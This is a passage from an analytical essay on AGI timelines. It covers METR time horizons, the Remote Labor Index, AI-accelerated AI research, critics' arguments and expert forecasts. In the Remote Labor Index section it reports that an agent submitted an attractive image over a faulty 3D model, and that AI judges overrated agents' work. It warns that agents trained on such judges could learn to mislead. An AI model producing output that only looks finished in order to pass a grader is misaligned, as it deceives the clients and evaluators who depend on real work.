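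The starting point was a lower bound, so the date could be earlier. But at that date a model would complete month-long tasks only 50 per cent of the time. With the slope in the example, reaching 80 per cent would take another 2.3 doublings, which would add 9 to 16 months. Most importantly, the calculation applies only to tasks like those METR measured.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

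This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, because about three of the roughly four doublings in horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in the easy range. It doesn't weaken the later part, since the four further doublings to Mythos Preview were all in the range where longer tasks are also harder. Nobody knows whether difficulty still rises with length for tasks that take weeks.

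METR's update of 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks, reported that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly" and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

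These results are some of the best recent evidence for premise 2, because the same organisation tested the same generation of models on both kinds of work. But they don't show that judgement has stopped improving, and a hopeless design and a nearly useful one could both score zero.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks extrapolations from METR's chart already exaggerate what models can do. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completed there were messier and much shorter than the chart suggests. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

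Such data also have a selection problem, because people tend to give better models harder and vaguer work. Success rates may therefore rise slowly even while the models improve quickly. METR avoids this by keeping its tasks fixed, but this limits it to tasks that can be fixed and scored. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that METR's figures don't apply to office work than that progress has slowed.

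### Whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete jobs that clients paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. The freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The organisers left out work that requires physical labour, long-term evaluation or talking to the client.

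An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
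| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |

The last four scores come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects, because the American government restricted access to the model partway through the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate may now be higher.

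The scores support both sides. They rose sixfold in eight months, which is fast progress on work that no program can grade. But an agent that fails five projects in six is far from doing nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Half the projects took 11.5 hours or less, so if a model's 16-hour horizon applied to freelance work, it would complete roughly half of them. Fable 5, which came out after Mythos Preview, completed fewer than one in six.

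Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that no individual would do much better, since very few people can produce an architect's model, edit a video and design a ring, all to a professional standard. The test compares the agents with hundreds of specialists. But a person could learn any one of these trades with a year or two of practice, and a model that retains nothing between projects can't learn that way.

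The organisers also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges, which matters for premise 4. The AI judges ranked the agents correctly but rated their work much too highly. They put GPT-5.5's automation rate at almost three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was faulty. To notice this, an evaluator had to open the model in the right software and inspect it. An agent trained on these judges' ratings could learn to produce more misleading pictures. Better judges would remove that problem, but they would need to be good at using such software, and current agents are not.

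### When AI speeds up AI research

Even if current methods aren't enough, AI might help to find better ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do a growing share of AI research.
2. This makes progress in AI faster.
3. The better systems that result can do a still larger share.
4. The process continues until AI can do whatever people can do.

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI that helps build better AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work.

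Leading about a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily speed it up very much. If AI did 26 of every 100 hours of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the total would fall to 74 hours, making research 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly, or speed up all of it. The parts AI does badly, such as judging which experiment is worth running, could therefore hold back the whole process.

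Anthropic let METR investigate the actual effect from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Staff mainly used the models as assistants. Some said in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

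Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later about 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

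That extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this finding.

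METR's estimate also concerns well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and METR said it might exaggerate the real improvement. An objector would expect the rate of progress on such tasks to double, given premises 1 and 4. Faster research would undermine the weak conclusion only if some of it went into making models better at open-ended work. Some of it might, since a company could set its AI researchers to work on better judges or lasting memory. But success on these problems is hard to recognise, and METR's staff found none of the models' ideas for new tests useful.

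### Insight and "anthropogenic debt"

Other researchers think present work will not be enough, however much it speeds up. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that current models carry an "anthropogenic debt", meaning that people have done the hard parts of every problem the models solve. People choose the problem, the training data, the design of the network and the measure of success, and the model only adjusts its parameters.

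He thinks models particularly lack insight, the ability to see a problem in a new way. His example is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same insight works for a board of any size, whereas someone using trial and error could try millions of arrangements and would have to start again for each new size.

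Roitblat admits that models can repeat this solution because people have published it, but he predicts that current models can't solve insight problems with no known answer. This prediction is clear, and it has failed if any of the mathematics of 2026 required insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the obvious counterexample, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes many other results from November alone.

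The idea of a debt has held up better. VentureBeat also says that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, as Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis, and must interpret the results. But this kind of debt doesn't rule out general intelligence, since people owe similar debts. They don't design their own brains, and they learn most of what they know from parents, teachers and books. The relevant measure is how much help a system needs with a new problem, which has been falling.

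### Learning from little data

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. Some of his predictions about language models have failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations.

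LeCun's current argument is about learning. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no self-driving cars that could handle every road in all conditions, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported. He argued that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of recordings. Other users answered that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Both replies have some merit, but together they don't explain such a large gap.

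Perhaps larger models would learn from less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has examined this idea, which starts from the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Leading models have perhaps 5 trillion parameters, so another factor of 20 might make them as efficient as people. He tested it against a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for the penalty a model ends up with after pretraining:

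penalty = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants, and the researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When engineers divide their computing power between model size and data in the best way, the middle term is β/α, or 0.82, times the last term. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so its last term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total. Engineers could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

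A leading model trains on tens of trillions of words or parts of words, while a 20-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million, so the gap is a factor of around 100,000. A factor of 8.5 is very little by comparison, so if the formula holds, no increase in model size will close the gap.

This is the best argument that something new is needed, although it covers only pretraining on text with one kind of network, and other learning methods would have different constants. AGI as defined here also requires only that a system pick up new tasks about as well as people do, which models can often do from a few examples in the prompt, and not that it learned from as little data as a person did. The shortage of data matters most for skills that leave few written records, perhaps including giving good advice.

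### What sceptics and experts have predicted

Gary Marcus is one of the few sceptics to have risked a public bet on what AI will achieve. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks, such as learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, now look achievable. But three of them are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, so Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one. These three results, specified in advance, would count as exceptional creativity, but almost no human being could achieve them.

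Marcus's doubts about current methods were common among researchers. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the results of 2026, and its question was about scaling, meaning more computing power and data for existing methods. Companies have also added new training methods and ways of using tools. Someone could therefore doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect ordinary research to find what is missing.

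Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded from the Riemann proof that models no longer lack intelligence. He wrote that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). But Dreyfus thought machines would never acquire know-how, and much of practical judgement consists of it, so closing these gaps may be harder than the routine engineering Wang's list suggests.

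### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts of AGI range from next year to the next century. The table shows some well-known ones. *AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. The Metaculus website combines its users' predictions, and the table shows its forecast as of July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate from 50 to 65 per cent in November 2026, according to Inc. Russia.

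| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI far better than people at every cognitive task | End of 2027 |
| Shane Legg | AGI | 65 per cent chance by 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes four set tests, including a short Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
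| Superforecasters | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts in the same survey | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that could take over every occupation on those terms | 2116 |

Different definitions explain much of this spread. The clearest case is the AI Impacts survey, where the dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Researchers apparently imagined something much harder when asked about occupations, or hadn't thought about either question for long. Metaculus users add four years for a harder set of tests, one of which requires a robot.

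The dates of 2047 and 2050 also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance. Because 2050 is their median date if it does arrive, their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then, and an even chance only some years later. Their standard is higher than AGI as defined here, because most people aren't better than nine in ten professionals at anything. A system could reach ordinary human level in every area well before it met that standard.

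Legg and the experts would probably still be many years apart if they used the same definition, and there is reason to think the later dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The AI Impacts survey's date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The early forecasts may be too early, because *AI 2027* and the extrapolations from METR's chart are based mainly on tasks that a program can mark, and Naam's data suggest that AI has been improving more slowly at real work.
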